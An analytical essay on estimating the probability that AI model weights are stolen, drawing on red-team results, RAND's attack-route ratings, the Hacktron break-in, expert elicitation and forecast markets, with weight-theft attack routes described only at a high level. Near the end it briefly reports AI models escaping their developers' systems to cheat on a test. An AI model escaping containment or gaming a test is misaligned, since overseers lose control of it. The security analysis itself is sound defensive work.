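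The number of weaknesses that testers find is a poor substitute for the number of attempts. Cyentia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* describes a study of 25,159 software flaws published between 2016 and 2018, of which security companies saw attackers exploit only 921, or 3.7%, within a year. The true share was probably higher, since some attackers go unseen. A leading AI developer also attracts more interest than the average user of flawed software. Even so, a developer whose testers find 20 flaws should not expect 20 attacks.

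### When the conversion goes wrong

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same overlooked weakness, p stays at 10% regardless of the number of attempts, whereas the formula gives 63% for ten attempts a year. In an intermediate case, a weakness has a 20% chance of existing, and each attempt has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. A single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time, but ten attempts give a p of about 20%.

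In principle, a developer could find out which case applies by having several teams test the same system separately. If all the teams succeed or all fail, their results probably depend on the same weakness. In practice, a developer repairs a flaw as soon as a team reports it, so the next team tests a different system. After the repair, the flaw is less dangerous than the earlier success suggests, but that success is still evidence of how often the developer makes such mistakes.

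Testers may also be much weaker than the attackers the analyst is worried about. A standard state operation in RAND's scheme has 100 people and a year. Suppose a red team succeeds in 10% of two-week tests, and each further two weeks would add an independent 10% chance. Over 50 weeks, the chance of success would be 93%. This calculation is too simple, because a team tries its best ideas first and may run out of them, but it shows that a low success rate in short tests doesn't rule out a high chance of theft over a year. Tests can also overstate the danger from cautious attackers, because a red team doesn't risk prison and some tests give it access that a real attacker would have to gain first.

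Many security tests don't get close to the weights. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. CAISI built a trial attack that got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Success rates like this are rarely published, but this one has little to do with weights. Putting 50% and two attempts a year into the formula gives a 63% probability that an attacker gets past the product's protections at least once in a year, which is much less serious than stealing the weights.

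When a security test covers only some of the steps needed to steal the weights, an analyst can estimate the chance of success at each remaining step and multiply. NIST, the American standards agency, does this for attacks on computer networks. In one of its examples, the first two steps towards a database have success chances of 80% and 90%, so an attacker completes both 72% of the time. For weights, suppose that a red team gets into the internal network in 10% of tests, and that one in five such intrusions would lead on to the weights. The success rate per attempt is then 2%, and two attempts a year give an annual probability of theft, p, of about 4%. The one-in-five figure is the most important number in this estimate, but the test provided no evidence for it. The last step, copying the weights out, could also become easier. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera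 and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compressing the weights could cut the time this takes from months to days.

### RAND's ratings of 38 attack routes

Where no test exists, an analyst might use RAND's list of 38 routes that could help someone steal weights. For each of five attacker classes, RAND rates a route's chance of success from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table shows how many routes have each rating.

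| Attacker class | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 28 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2, lone professionals | 23 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3, crime syndicates or insiders | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

These ratings are expert judgements rather than red-team results. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The experts gave ratings, commented on RAND's drafts and then discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final ratings as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. If an expert called a route infeasible but attackers of that class had already used it, RAND set the claim aside.

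RAND's percentages are much less alarming given how it defines the target and success. It assumes the target is an average technology company with basic defences, equivalent to SL1, and leading AI developers are better protected. It also counts an attack as successful even if the attacker only gets closer to the weights. A rating of 5 therefore means that a single operation using that route would very probably gain something useful from a weakly defended company.

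Adding up the chances of success for each route therefore doesn't give p. For an amateur with $1,000, the midpoints of the 38 bands add up to 640%. Treating the routes as independent gives 99.9%. Both figures are too high because the amateur can't afford to try every route, several routes depend on the same mistakes by the company, and success on one route is usually only the first step in a theft.

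Multiplying the ratings doesn't work either. RAND's ratings already account for whether the attacker could first carry out any other attacks that a route requires, so multiplying would count those attacks twice and make the result too low. The range would also be wide, since three steps rated 4 would give between 22% and 51%. An analyst should also leave out distillation, one of the 38 routes, because it doesn't count towards p.

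The ratings for states may be especially unreliable. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker attackers, and less about spies, suppliers and physical break-ins than about ordinary hacking. RAND thinks it may have underestimated the threat, since many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also says in one place that the ratings apply to the most capable attacker in a class, and in another that they apply to an arbitrary one. That could make a large difference for OC3, which includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees.

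RAND used the ratings to decide which defences belong in which security level, and they suit that purpose better. They can also help identify what a red-team test has missed. RAND gives standard state operations at least a 40% chance of success on each of the five routes that work through people, such as bribery and extortion. No red team will threaten a developer's staff, so a developer can do well in every test and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

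### The Hacktron break-in

In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm, described how they had used Anthropic's Claude to help break into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reports that the researchers went from investigating a software flaw to reaching an internal OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours. They combined a flaw in another organisation's software, which OpenAI used for its public forum, with one in OpenAI's own login system.

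Reports differ on how many employees' accounts the researchers accessed. Bradbury mentions one, while The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) refers to several. The researchers used such an account to reach the repository, where they submitted a harmless proposed change as proof. They avoided looking at sensitive information and went no further.

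The reports describe access to accounts and code, but not to weights. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two, so they can't tell whether a hostile team could have gone on to reach the weights. The break-in would probably count as a success under RAND's definition, since internal code could help someone plan the next step. It was not a theft under the definition of p, or even clearly a near miss.

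OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and paid the firm $6,500. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has resolved the issues. The researchers had gained access on 25 July, almost two months before the public heard of it. The quick repair limited the danger after the report, but it does not show how long the flaws had existed or whether anyone else had found them.

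Сизов also quotes Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, who said that anyone could break into a company like OpenAI with these tools for $200 a month. This is an overstatement, because the three researchers were professionals and had begun looking for flaws at leading AI companies some months earlier, work that the 72 hours leave out. The evidence better supports his suggestion that such attacks are getting easier. Claude Opus 4.8 helped the team find the forum flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the team had a working attack overnight. A red-team result from spring 2026 might therefore have been out of date by summer, even if the developer had changed nothing.

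### How far one success should move an estimate

By Bayes' rule, the weight to give a single break-in depends on how much more likely it was if the developer's defences are weak than if they are strong.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks a developer is equally likely to have strong defences, with a 5% chance of theft each year, or weak ones, with a 20% chance. The starting estimate is the average, 12.5%. Suppose also an outside team has a 3% chance of getting as far as Hacktron did if the defences are strong, and a 10% chance if they are weak. If only one team tried and it succeeded, the odds of weak defences rise from 1:1 to 10:3, which is a probability of about 77%. The new estimate is 0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 5%, or about 16.5%.

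But a bug bounty invites anyone to try. If 20 teams tried independently, at least one would probably succeed against weak defences, and there is a good chance that one would succeed against strong defences too.

| What happened | Chance if defences are strong | Chance if defences are weak | New probability of weak defences | New estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team tried and succeeded | 3% | 10% | 77% | 16.5% |
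| 20 teams tried and at least one succeeded | 46% | 88% | 66% | 14.9% |
| 20 teams tried and all failed | 54% | 12% | 18% | 7.7% |

With these inputs, the break-in should raise the estimate by two to four percentage points. An analyst who was 90% sure beforehand that the defences were strong would raise it by less, from 6.5% to 7.6% if 20 teams had tried. Twenty failures would have been stronger evidence than one success among 20 teams, but the public rarely hears about failures.

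A bigger change would make sense if the researchers had reached the weights, or if it turned out that very few teams had tried. The likelihoods also have to reflect what attackers can do now. If new AI models make this kind of break-in easy against almost any company, Hacktron's success is weaker evidence that OpenAI in particular is careless, and stronger evidence that p is higher for every developer. Bradbury's report gives some support to p being higher for every developer, because dozens of other online services shared one of the two flaws. So an analyst who raises the estimate for OpenAI should probably raise it for other developers too.

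### What developers publish about their tests

Developers publish much more about the fact that they test their security than about the results. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced its next internal "security sprint", in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses alongside its own teams. Hale (2026) reports in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* that OpenAI was also raising its bug bounty rewards. Both steps should improve security, and higher rewards may bring more flaws to light. But the announcement contains no success rate because the sprint hadn't happened yet, and outsiders will learn how it went only if OpenAI later discloses the results.

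Developers have a good reason not to publish detailed reports of security tests, since the details could help attackers. But they also benefit from publishing the tests that their security passed. Outside researchers, by contrast, benefit most from publishing successful break-ins, because a break-in at OpenAI makes a small firm famous and months of failed attempts get little attention.

The resulting bias can be very large in either direction. Suppose that red teams succeed in 10 tests out of 100. A developer that publishes 90% of the failures and 30% of the successes will report 81 failures and three successes, an apparent success rate of under 4%. If researchers instead publish 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, readers will see eight successes and four or five failures, an apparent rate of about 64%. At two attempts a year, the true rate of 10% gives a p of 18%, while the two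 published records give 7% and 72%.

An analyst could correct for this by estimating how likely each kind of result is to be published, but those estimates would be guesses and would largely determine the answer. Developers would help more by announcing how many tests they planned and then reporting on all of them. They could give each testing team's size, time, starting access and how close it came to the weights, without describing any weakness. A developer that considers even this too risky could let an independent assessor see every result and publish only the totals.

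## Estimating theft from expert judgement and forecasts

Records of espionage contain few failed attempts, and security tests don't show how many attempts to expect, so estimating the probability of theft requires judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way to use it: several experts give probabilities, and the organisers combine them. The nuclear industry commonly relies on this method because serious reactor accidents are also too rare to estimate their probability from past cases alone.

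### Asking about an exact event

A question asking experts to estimate the probability of theft should specify the developer, the model, the period, the attacker and whether undetected thefts count. For example, the organisers could ask, "What is the probability that, during 2027, a standard state operation (OC4) obtains a usable copy of the weights of this developer's most capable model, whether or not anyone finds out?" They also have to define a usable copy. If they only ask, "How likely is it that someone steals a leading AI model?", one expert may answer for a single company over the next year and another for the whole industry up to 2030, so their numbers could differ widely even if they agree about everything.

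Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...*, a question on a website where people bet play money, shows how much detail a forecasting question can need. A theft counts only if the model took more than 10^26 calculations to train and the developer had annual revenue above $500 million. A copy saved partway through training counts if training was at least 70% complete. The rules also specify who must blame Russia. A statement from the US government would be enough, but a security firm's report would need support from a major news outlet.

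Rules like these prevent most arguments about who was right, but they cover only thefts that become public. Researchers can also ask forecasters for the probability of any theft, which is an input to the formula, and later use the announcements to check how accurate the forecasters were.

Experts should answer separately for each attacker class, because someone who has spent years investigating criminal gangs may know little about intelligence services. Separate answers can also be checked against an expert's overall estimate. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of theft by criminals or insiders, 10% by a standard state operation and 20% by a top-priority one. The chance of at least one theft must then be between 20% and 35%, so an expert who also gave 15% for all attackers together would have to revise at least one answer.

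Some experts may find it easier to estimate the parts of p than p itself. To model AI risk, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) ask how many groups would carry out a kind of attack, how often each would try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method in nine models of cyberattacks. For weight theft, the damage belongs in R_O and the other answers give the hazard rate. If four groups each try once every two years, with a 3% chance of success per attempt, the hazard rate is 0.06 a year and p is just under 6%.

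Murray and colleagues warn that splitting the event into steps always leaves out some routes, whereas an expert who judges the event as a whole can draw on everything they know about how it tends to happen. Two experts may also have different routes in mind when they estimate the same step. It therefore seems wise to ask experts for the overall probability too, and to discuss any large gap between that and the probability implied by their step estimates.

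### Private estimates, then discussion

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes an estimate alone, then discusses it with the other experts and may revise it. The organisers combine only the second set of estimates.

The private round comes first because people tend to move towards the first number they hear, especially if a senior colleague says it. The discussion is most useful for finding out why people differ, and it doesn't have to produce agreement. For example, an expert who says 2% may not know how many employees can access the weights, and one who says 30% may have counted distillation as theft.

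Background reading can clear up some of these differences in advance. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) prepared three papers for participants in an expert workshop on AI and cybersecurity, one of them on securing model weights. A shared reading list can also lead everyone to make the same mistake, so it should include work by people who disagree with each other.

Murray and colleagues make their questions conditional on what AI can do. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. They ask this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can use its test results to read a new estimate off the curve. This would suit weight theft well because a newer model can suddenly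 make an attack much easier, as in the Hacktron break-in.

One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and security well, so Murray and colleagues also tried using AI models as experts. They wrote five professional profiles, such as a red team leader, had a language model answer as each of them, and averaged the answers. The results closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups. But the five sets of answers came from the same model and probably share most of their errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are correct.

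They also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad numbers. Before sending 12 probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, they falsified three, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for ordinary cyberattacks, where plenty of data exist, but they tested only one reviewer, and errors about secret state operations would be harder to spot.

### From a range to a single probability

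For each quantity, Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Thinking about the extremes should make experts less overconfident. The analyst can also use the answers to fit a probability distribution, which shows how likely the expert considers each possible value.

The formula for total risk uses the average of that distribution, which can be well above the best guess. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 5% for p, with a range of 2% to 15% and a confidence of just under 80%. A beta distribution, the type that Murray and colleagues use for probabilities, can match these answers, and its average is about 9%. The average is higher because the true value could be ten points above the best guess but can't be more than five points below it. An analyst who used 5%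 would understate the contribution from theft by almost half.

The same thing happens with quantities that have no natural upper limit, such as the number of attempts in a year. For these, Murray and colleagues use a related distribution whose average is

(lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) / 6

If the number of attempts could be anything from 0 to 10 and is most likely to be 2, the average is 3.

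A computer then draws random values from the distributions many times and calculates the risk each time. Each run is equally likely to use any expert's answers, so a careless expert influences the result as much as a careful one.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to give better experts more weight. The organisers include questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain the truth for only four questions out of ten is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly in about one in 7,000 sets of ten questions. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, because a range of 0% to 100% always contains the right percentage but gives no information.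 Experts who score too badly get no weight.

No theft of a leading model has been confirmed, so the organisers would have to test experts on related questions. They could ask what share of newly published software flaws attackers exploit within a year, or how many of a developer's next ten red-team tests will succeed. Skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting operations by foreign intelligence services, but the answers would at least show who is overconfident about computer security in general.

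The best evidence so far on how well experts forecast AI risks comes from biology. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
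| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median of the 30 biosecurity experts lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Chance in a small trial can't explain the error for the group with AI. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 20 of roughly 75 novices should have finished all the tasks, but only about four did.

The virologists know the most about this kind of work, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Their forecasts were far too high even for novices without AI, so their error wasn't mainly about AI. Perhaps people who do a task every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups ranked in the same order more than three quarters of the time. Of the 15 most accurate people across 12 questions, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

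An elicitation about theft should therefore include people with a good forecasting record as well as security specialists. Professional hackers might overestimate the chance of a break-in for the same reason that virologists overestimated novices, and a developer's own security staff might underestimate it.

Theft forecasts could be too high or too low, because they depend both on how fast AI improves at hacking and on how much that helps real thieves. Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on a test, while the forecasters of the trial overestimated AI's practical effect. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that theft forecasts are about five times too high.

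### Combining different answers

Pooling the forecasts of 77 people did not remove the error in the laboratory study, because most of them were wrong in the same direction. Pooling helps only with errors that differ from person to person, and even then the result depends on how the forecasts are combined.

Suppose that three experts put p at 1%, 5% and 40%. Their average is about 15%. Another common method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean:

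(1/99 × 5/95 × 40/60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.071

Odds of 0.071 correspond to a probability of 0.071 / 1.071, or about 7%. With the R_C of 0.1% and R_O of 2% used earlier, the same expert estimates give a total risk of 0.39% when combined using the average and 0.23% when combined using the geometric mean.

The methods also react differently to extreme answers.

| Method | 1%, 5%, 40% | 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 1%, 5%, 80% |
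|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.3% | 15.0% | 28.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

One alarmed expert can dominate the average, which is almost the same whether the calmest expert says 1% or 0.01%. One very confident sceptic can pull the geometric mean close to zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either estimate is, which protects it from careless answers but also discards whatever the expert who said 40% knows.

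The average is the right choice if one of the three experts has the correct picture and the analyst has no idea which. Each expert then has a one in three chance of being right, and the law of total probability gives 15.3%. Murray and colleagues' method is equivalent, since it picks an expert at random for each run. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the experts are looking at the same situation and each has made some error in judging the odds. It is also convenient for updating. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, so the result is the same whether the experts update before or after pooling.

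For theft, experts often seem to disagree about how the world works, for example whether intelligence services already have people inside the leading companies. This is a reason to use the average, as long as the analyst has grounds to take each expert seriously. The weights given to the experts can affect the result as much as the choice of method. If the three experts' answers to test questions justified weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, the weighted average would be 6.5%. A developer that publishes a pooled figure should also publish the individual answers, so that readers can see how much the figure depends on the method.

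### Published forecasts of theft

No one seems to have published a full elicitation of theft probabilities for each attacker class, but there are some polls and a few small forecasting questions. For the AI 2027 scenario, Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Manifold has a play-money market about Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, titled *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...*

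Two further questions come from Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities and earn points for accuracy. *Will it be confirmed before 2027...* is about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) is about OPT-175B, a language model that Meta shared with researchers on request.

| Event | Source | Forecast | Date | People |
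|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals a leading US model before 2030 | Dean | "Strong consensus" | Published April 2025 | Workshop participants |
| One of four developers discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attackers stole a private model's weights, before 2027 | Manifold | 41% | May 2026 | 36 traders |
| An authoritative source blames a Russian group for stealing a leading model's weights, before 2030 | Manifold | 50% | December 2025 | 3 traders |
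| Confirmation before 2027 that the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident took OpenAI weights | Metaculus | 7% | September 2026 | 14 forecasters |
| OPT-175B's weights become public through a leak or hack before 2023 | Metaculus | 1% | 2022 | 57 forecasters |

Averaging these figures would make no sense, because they refer to different events. Most of them are also not estimates of p.

Dean takes the consensus in the workshop poll as a sign that current security is far from stopping states. But participants could agree without thinking a theft very likely. If each thought a theft was 60% likely and voted for the more likely answer, the vote would be unanimous. People who attend workshops on AI security may also worry about theft more than other security professionals do. The period and the number of developers matter too. A 90% chance of a theft in the US industry over five years, spread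 over five developers, is only about 9% per developer per year.

Manifold's 41% was the chance of an announced theft from at least one of four developers in the roughly seven months that remained. If the hazard is constant and the same for each developer, the chance of an announced theft is 20% per developer per year. If developers announce a quarter of all thefts, as in an earlier example, the chance of any theft, announced or not, is about 60% per developer per year. The question also covers any private model, not just the best one, and it might not count theft by an employee who walks out with a copy.

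That 60% is hard to reconcile with the estimates from the record, which were around 2.5% to 5% a year. One trader noted that no major developer had reported a weight theft in the market's two and a half years. At the rate implied by 41%, there would have been only about a 10% chance of going that long without a reported theft.

The price itself deserves little trust, because a single bet of 78 units of play money moved it from 43.3% to 39.6%. Two traders who explained their bets, both apparently automated, put the probability at 18% and about 25%. One of them argued from the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals a model in early 2027, not in 2026. The market therefore drew partly on Dean's scenario, so the two sources are not independent.

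The date also matters when reading an old price. Someone who put the probability at 41% with seven months left, and has heard of no announcement since, should put it at about 6% by early December 2026 because less time remains, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

The 50% for Russia is even less informative. Manifold's markets usually open at 50% unless the creator chooses another number, and three traders may not have moved the probability far. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...* covers any theft or leak from a leading developer before 2030, which is closer to p for the whole industry, but it had only six forecasters by December 2024.

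The 7% on the Hugging Face question is the probability of something that has already either happened or not, so it can't serve as an annual rate. The question also requires confirmation by the end of 2026. A model that copies itself out belongs in the separate term s rather than in p. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models broke out to try to cheat on a test, so they had no obvious reason to take their own weights. A low figure is therefore reasonable, but it is little evidence about the danger from spies or criminals.

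The 2022 forecast of whether OPT-175B would leak is the only one in the table with a known outcome. The median was 1%, the mean was 3.4%, and no leak happened. This is very weak evidence that the forecasters were accurate, since someone who had said 10% would also have expected no leak. LLaMA leaked only a few weeks after the question closed, so 1% may still have been too low. The forecast covered only public leaks, not theft in general, so a secret copy held by a spy would not have counted.

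### Security standards as probabilities

Some numbers that look like forecasts are definitions. Dean's standard, a 95% chance of withstanding one attempt lasting under two months, defines what a developer at a given security level should achieve. Using it as a forecast also requires a judgement about which level the developer has reached.

Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) judged that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. Thiergart co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 possible. The Financial Times report of December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which suggests only modest progress since then.

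If these judgements are right, Dean's standard gives only a lower limit on the probability of theft by states. A developer that falls short of level 4 has, by definition, more than a 5% chance of losing its weights to a single standard state operation. With six independent attempts a year, p would be above 26%, but the standard doesn't determine whether it is 30% or 90%.

People may also interpret the same security level as implying very different risks. *Implications of the AI security gap*, which argues that AI companies are a long way from withstanding attacks by states, quotes RAND's description of SL5 as security that could thwart "most" top-priority operations. One might take this to mean that a two-year top-priority effort would fail 80–90% of the time, which gives a 10–20% chance of theft over two years, or roughly 5–11% a year. Under Dean's definition, a developer that only just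 reaches the top level has a 5% chance of theft in each two-month attempt. Over two years, twelve attempts in a row give a 46% chance of theft if they are independent, but 5% if they all depend on the same weakness. Anyone who cites "SL5" should therefore state the number of attempts and the period.

### Larger surveys

Some much larger surveys of experts touch on theft, but none seems to have published a probability for it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents thought basic security failures were likely to be the biggest cause of problems such as weight theft. This finding is useful for deciding what to fix, and it suggests that questions about ordinary criminals deserve as much care as questions about elite spies.

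Other surveys collect estimates of the final harm directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This estimate should already include the risk from stolen models, so it corresponds to R, the total risk for the whole world, rather than R_C. Adding a separate term for theft would count the same danger twice. To use such a panel for the formula, the organisers would have to ask for the probability of a theft and the probability of catastrophe with and without one.

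## Whether a deliberate attack can be given a probability

Historical records, security tests and expert judgement can all produce a value of p for the formula, but some risk analysts doubt that a deliberate attack has a probability of the kind the formula needs. Unlike a flood, a thief can study a developer's defences, wait for a better moment or rob someone else. If these analysts are right, more data about past thefts won't solve the problem.

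The debate comes mostly from research on terrorism. After September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which of many possible targets to protect, and several of its methods relied on one formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. For a single attempt to steal a model's weights, threat times vulnerability gives p, and R_O replaces consequence. An objection to the department's formula therefore also applies to the theft term, p × R_O.

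### Why the thief's choice matters

A thief decides whether, when and where to attack, and those decisions depend on the defences. If a developer makes its network harder to break into, a thief may bribe an employee instead, turn to another developer or give up. An estimate of p made before the change no longer applies. A low estimate can also make an attack more likely, because the developer may spend less on security and so become a more attractive target.

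The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this case in a 2008 critique of the department's formula. He argued that analysts can get ambiguous or mistaken results if they assign probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how that opponent pursues its goals. Attackers prefer targets that are both valuable and weakly defended, so the three factors are not independent, and multiplying separate estimates of them gives the wrong result (the dependence between p and R_O causes the same problem). Cox also showed that a defender can't work out how best to divide a budget just by ranking targets by their scores.

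In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the department's risk analysis and largely agreed. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break the problem down, but rejected multiplying them to calculate the risk of terrorism, because each factor can affect the others. It found only the risk analysis for natural disasters good enough to support the department's decisions.

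The chance of theft also depends on what the thief knows. In 2011 Gerald Brown and Cox pointed out that even experts with well-calibrated probabilities can mislead a defender, because the attacker acts on different information. Suppose there are ten ways into a developer's systems, and an analyst correctly judges that each has an independent 10% chance of being open. A thief who picks one at random will get in 10% of the time, but a thief who can quietly check all ten first will find at least one open 65% of the time. The analyst's 10% is right for each entrance but far too low as an estimate of the second thief's chance of success.

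### Two data centres

A fixed probability can lead a developer to the wrong decision. Suppose a developer keeps copies of the same model in two data centres, North and South, and one thief makes one attempt a year. The attempt would succeed 40% of the time at North and 30% at South. Based on past attempts, an analyst estimates an 80% chance that the thief will choose North. The developer can afford either to make North very secure or to make both sites moderately secure.

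| Option | Success at North | Success at South | p with a fixed 80/20 split | p if the thief picks the easier site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 40% | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Secure North only | 5% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Secure both moderately | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Securing both sites is better than securing only North, because a thief who sees the new defences at North will go to South and succeed 30% of the time. The fixed split makes securing only North appear twice as good as securing both. Multiplying by R_O doesn't correct this ranking, since the thief gets the same model at either site.

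The last column assumes that the thief knows which site is easier. A thief who hasn't heard about the work at North may still attack there and fail 95% of the time. If the thief notices the work with probability q, securing only North gives a p of q × 30% + (1 − q) × 5%, which is below 20% whenever q is below 60%. A developer that can keep its improvements secret might be right to put all its money into North.

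A fixed split can also make security look less useful than it is. If the thief would attack only if the chance of success were at least 25%, securing both sites would deter the attempt, and p would be zero instead of 20%.

### Can p survive the objection?

The simplest reply is that a probability can describe the estimator's uncertainty about someone else's choice. A goalkeeper facing a penalty may think there is a 60% chance that the kicker will shoot to the left. The kicker chooses freely and is trying to outwit the goalkeeper, but the 60% still summarizes what the goalkeeper knows. An analyst's p can have the same meaning. The formula for total risk then remains correct, because the law of total probability holds whether or not the harm is deliberate.

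This reply works better for forecasting than for choosing defences. In the first row of the table, the fixed split gives 38% and the true figure is 40%, so the analyst's forecast is nearly right if the developer changes nothing. The error appears when the developer uses the split to compare improvements.

To compare them, the analyst can estimate a separate p for each set of defences and each level of the model's value. The last column of the table does this and ranks the options correctly. The developer went wrong by assuming that p would stay the same, and an analyst can drop that assumption and still use probabilities.

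Analysts can calculate these conditional probabilities using game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others will do. Cox recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. In 2009 David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a related method, adversarial risk analysis. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, works out the attacker's best choice in each case, and so obtains a probability for each attack.

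In a simple example of weight theft, suppose an operation costs $10 million and a thief goes ahead only if the expected gain exceeds that. The analyst doesn't know what the model is worth to the thief and considers $50 million, $200 million and $1 billion equally likely. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is $5 million, $20 million or $100 million. The thief attacks in two of the three cases, so the probability of theft, p, is two thirds of 10%, or about 6.7%.

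Suppose better security lowers the chance of success to 4%. The thief then attacks only if they value the model at $1 billion, so p falls to 1.3%. Theft becomes five times less likely, although each attempt is only 2.5 times less likely to succeed, because better security also deters some attempts. If the next model is worth ten times as much and the defences stay the same, the thief attacks in all three cases and p rises to 4%.

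Such a model makes the reasoning visible, but its inputs are still guesses. An intelligence service may not weigh costs and gains like a business, and may not know its own chance of success. The sharp cut-off at $10 million also exaggerates how suddenly deterrence works. Game theory can show how p is likely to change when the defences or the AI model change, but it can't determine how high p was to begin with.

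A further reply is that if a developer leaves p out and presents R_C as its total risk, it has still set p × (R_O − R_C) to zero, which is correct only if theft is impossible or makes no difference to the risk. In the earlier worked example, the omission would lower the total from 0.29% to 0.1%. The developer may only mean that it doesn't know p, which is reasonable, but someone who has to decide whether the model is safe enough will then treat p as zero.

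The objection therefore seems right about fixed probabilities used to compare defences, and wrong if it means that nobody should estimate p at all.

### Assuming the attack

Nuclear security avoids much of this problem by assuming that the attack happens. Authorities describe a *design basis threat*, the kind of attacker a site must be able to defeat, and operators design and test their defences against it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Some details, such as the number of attackers, are secret. Mock attackers test the guards at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

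Sandia National Laboratories, an American laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and their security, uses a formula that makes the assumption explicit:

risk = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

P_A is the probability of an attack, P_E is the effectiveness of the defence and C is the consequence. P_E is the probability that the guards reach the attackers in time, multiplied by the probability that they then defeat them. If the first is 90% and the second 80%, the defence is 72% effective and fails 28% of the time. When analysts can't estimate P_A, they set it to 1 and calculate a conditional risk, which is the risk if someone attacks.

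For weights, the two probabilities could be the probability that the developer notices the copying before it is complete, and the probability that the developer then manages to cut the connection. Red teams can test both. Both assume an attack is under way, so nobody has to guess what a foreign government intends, and the developer has no reason to relax its security if an attack seems unlikely.

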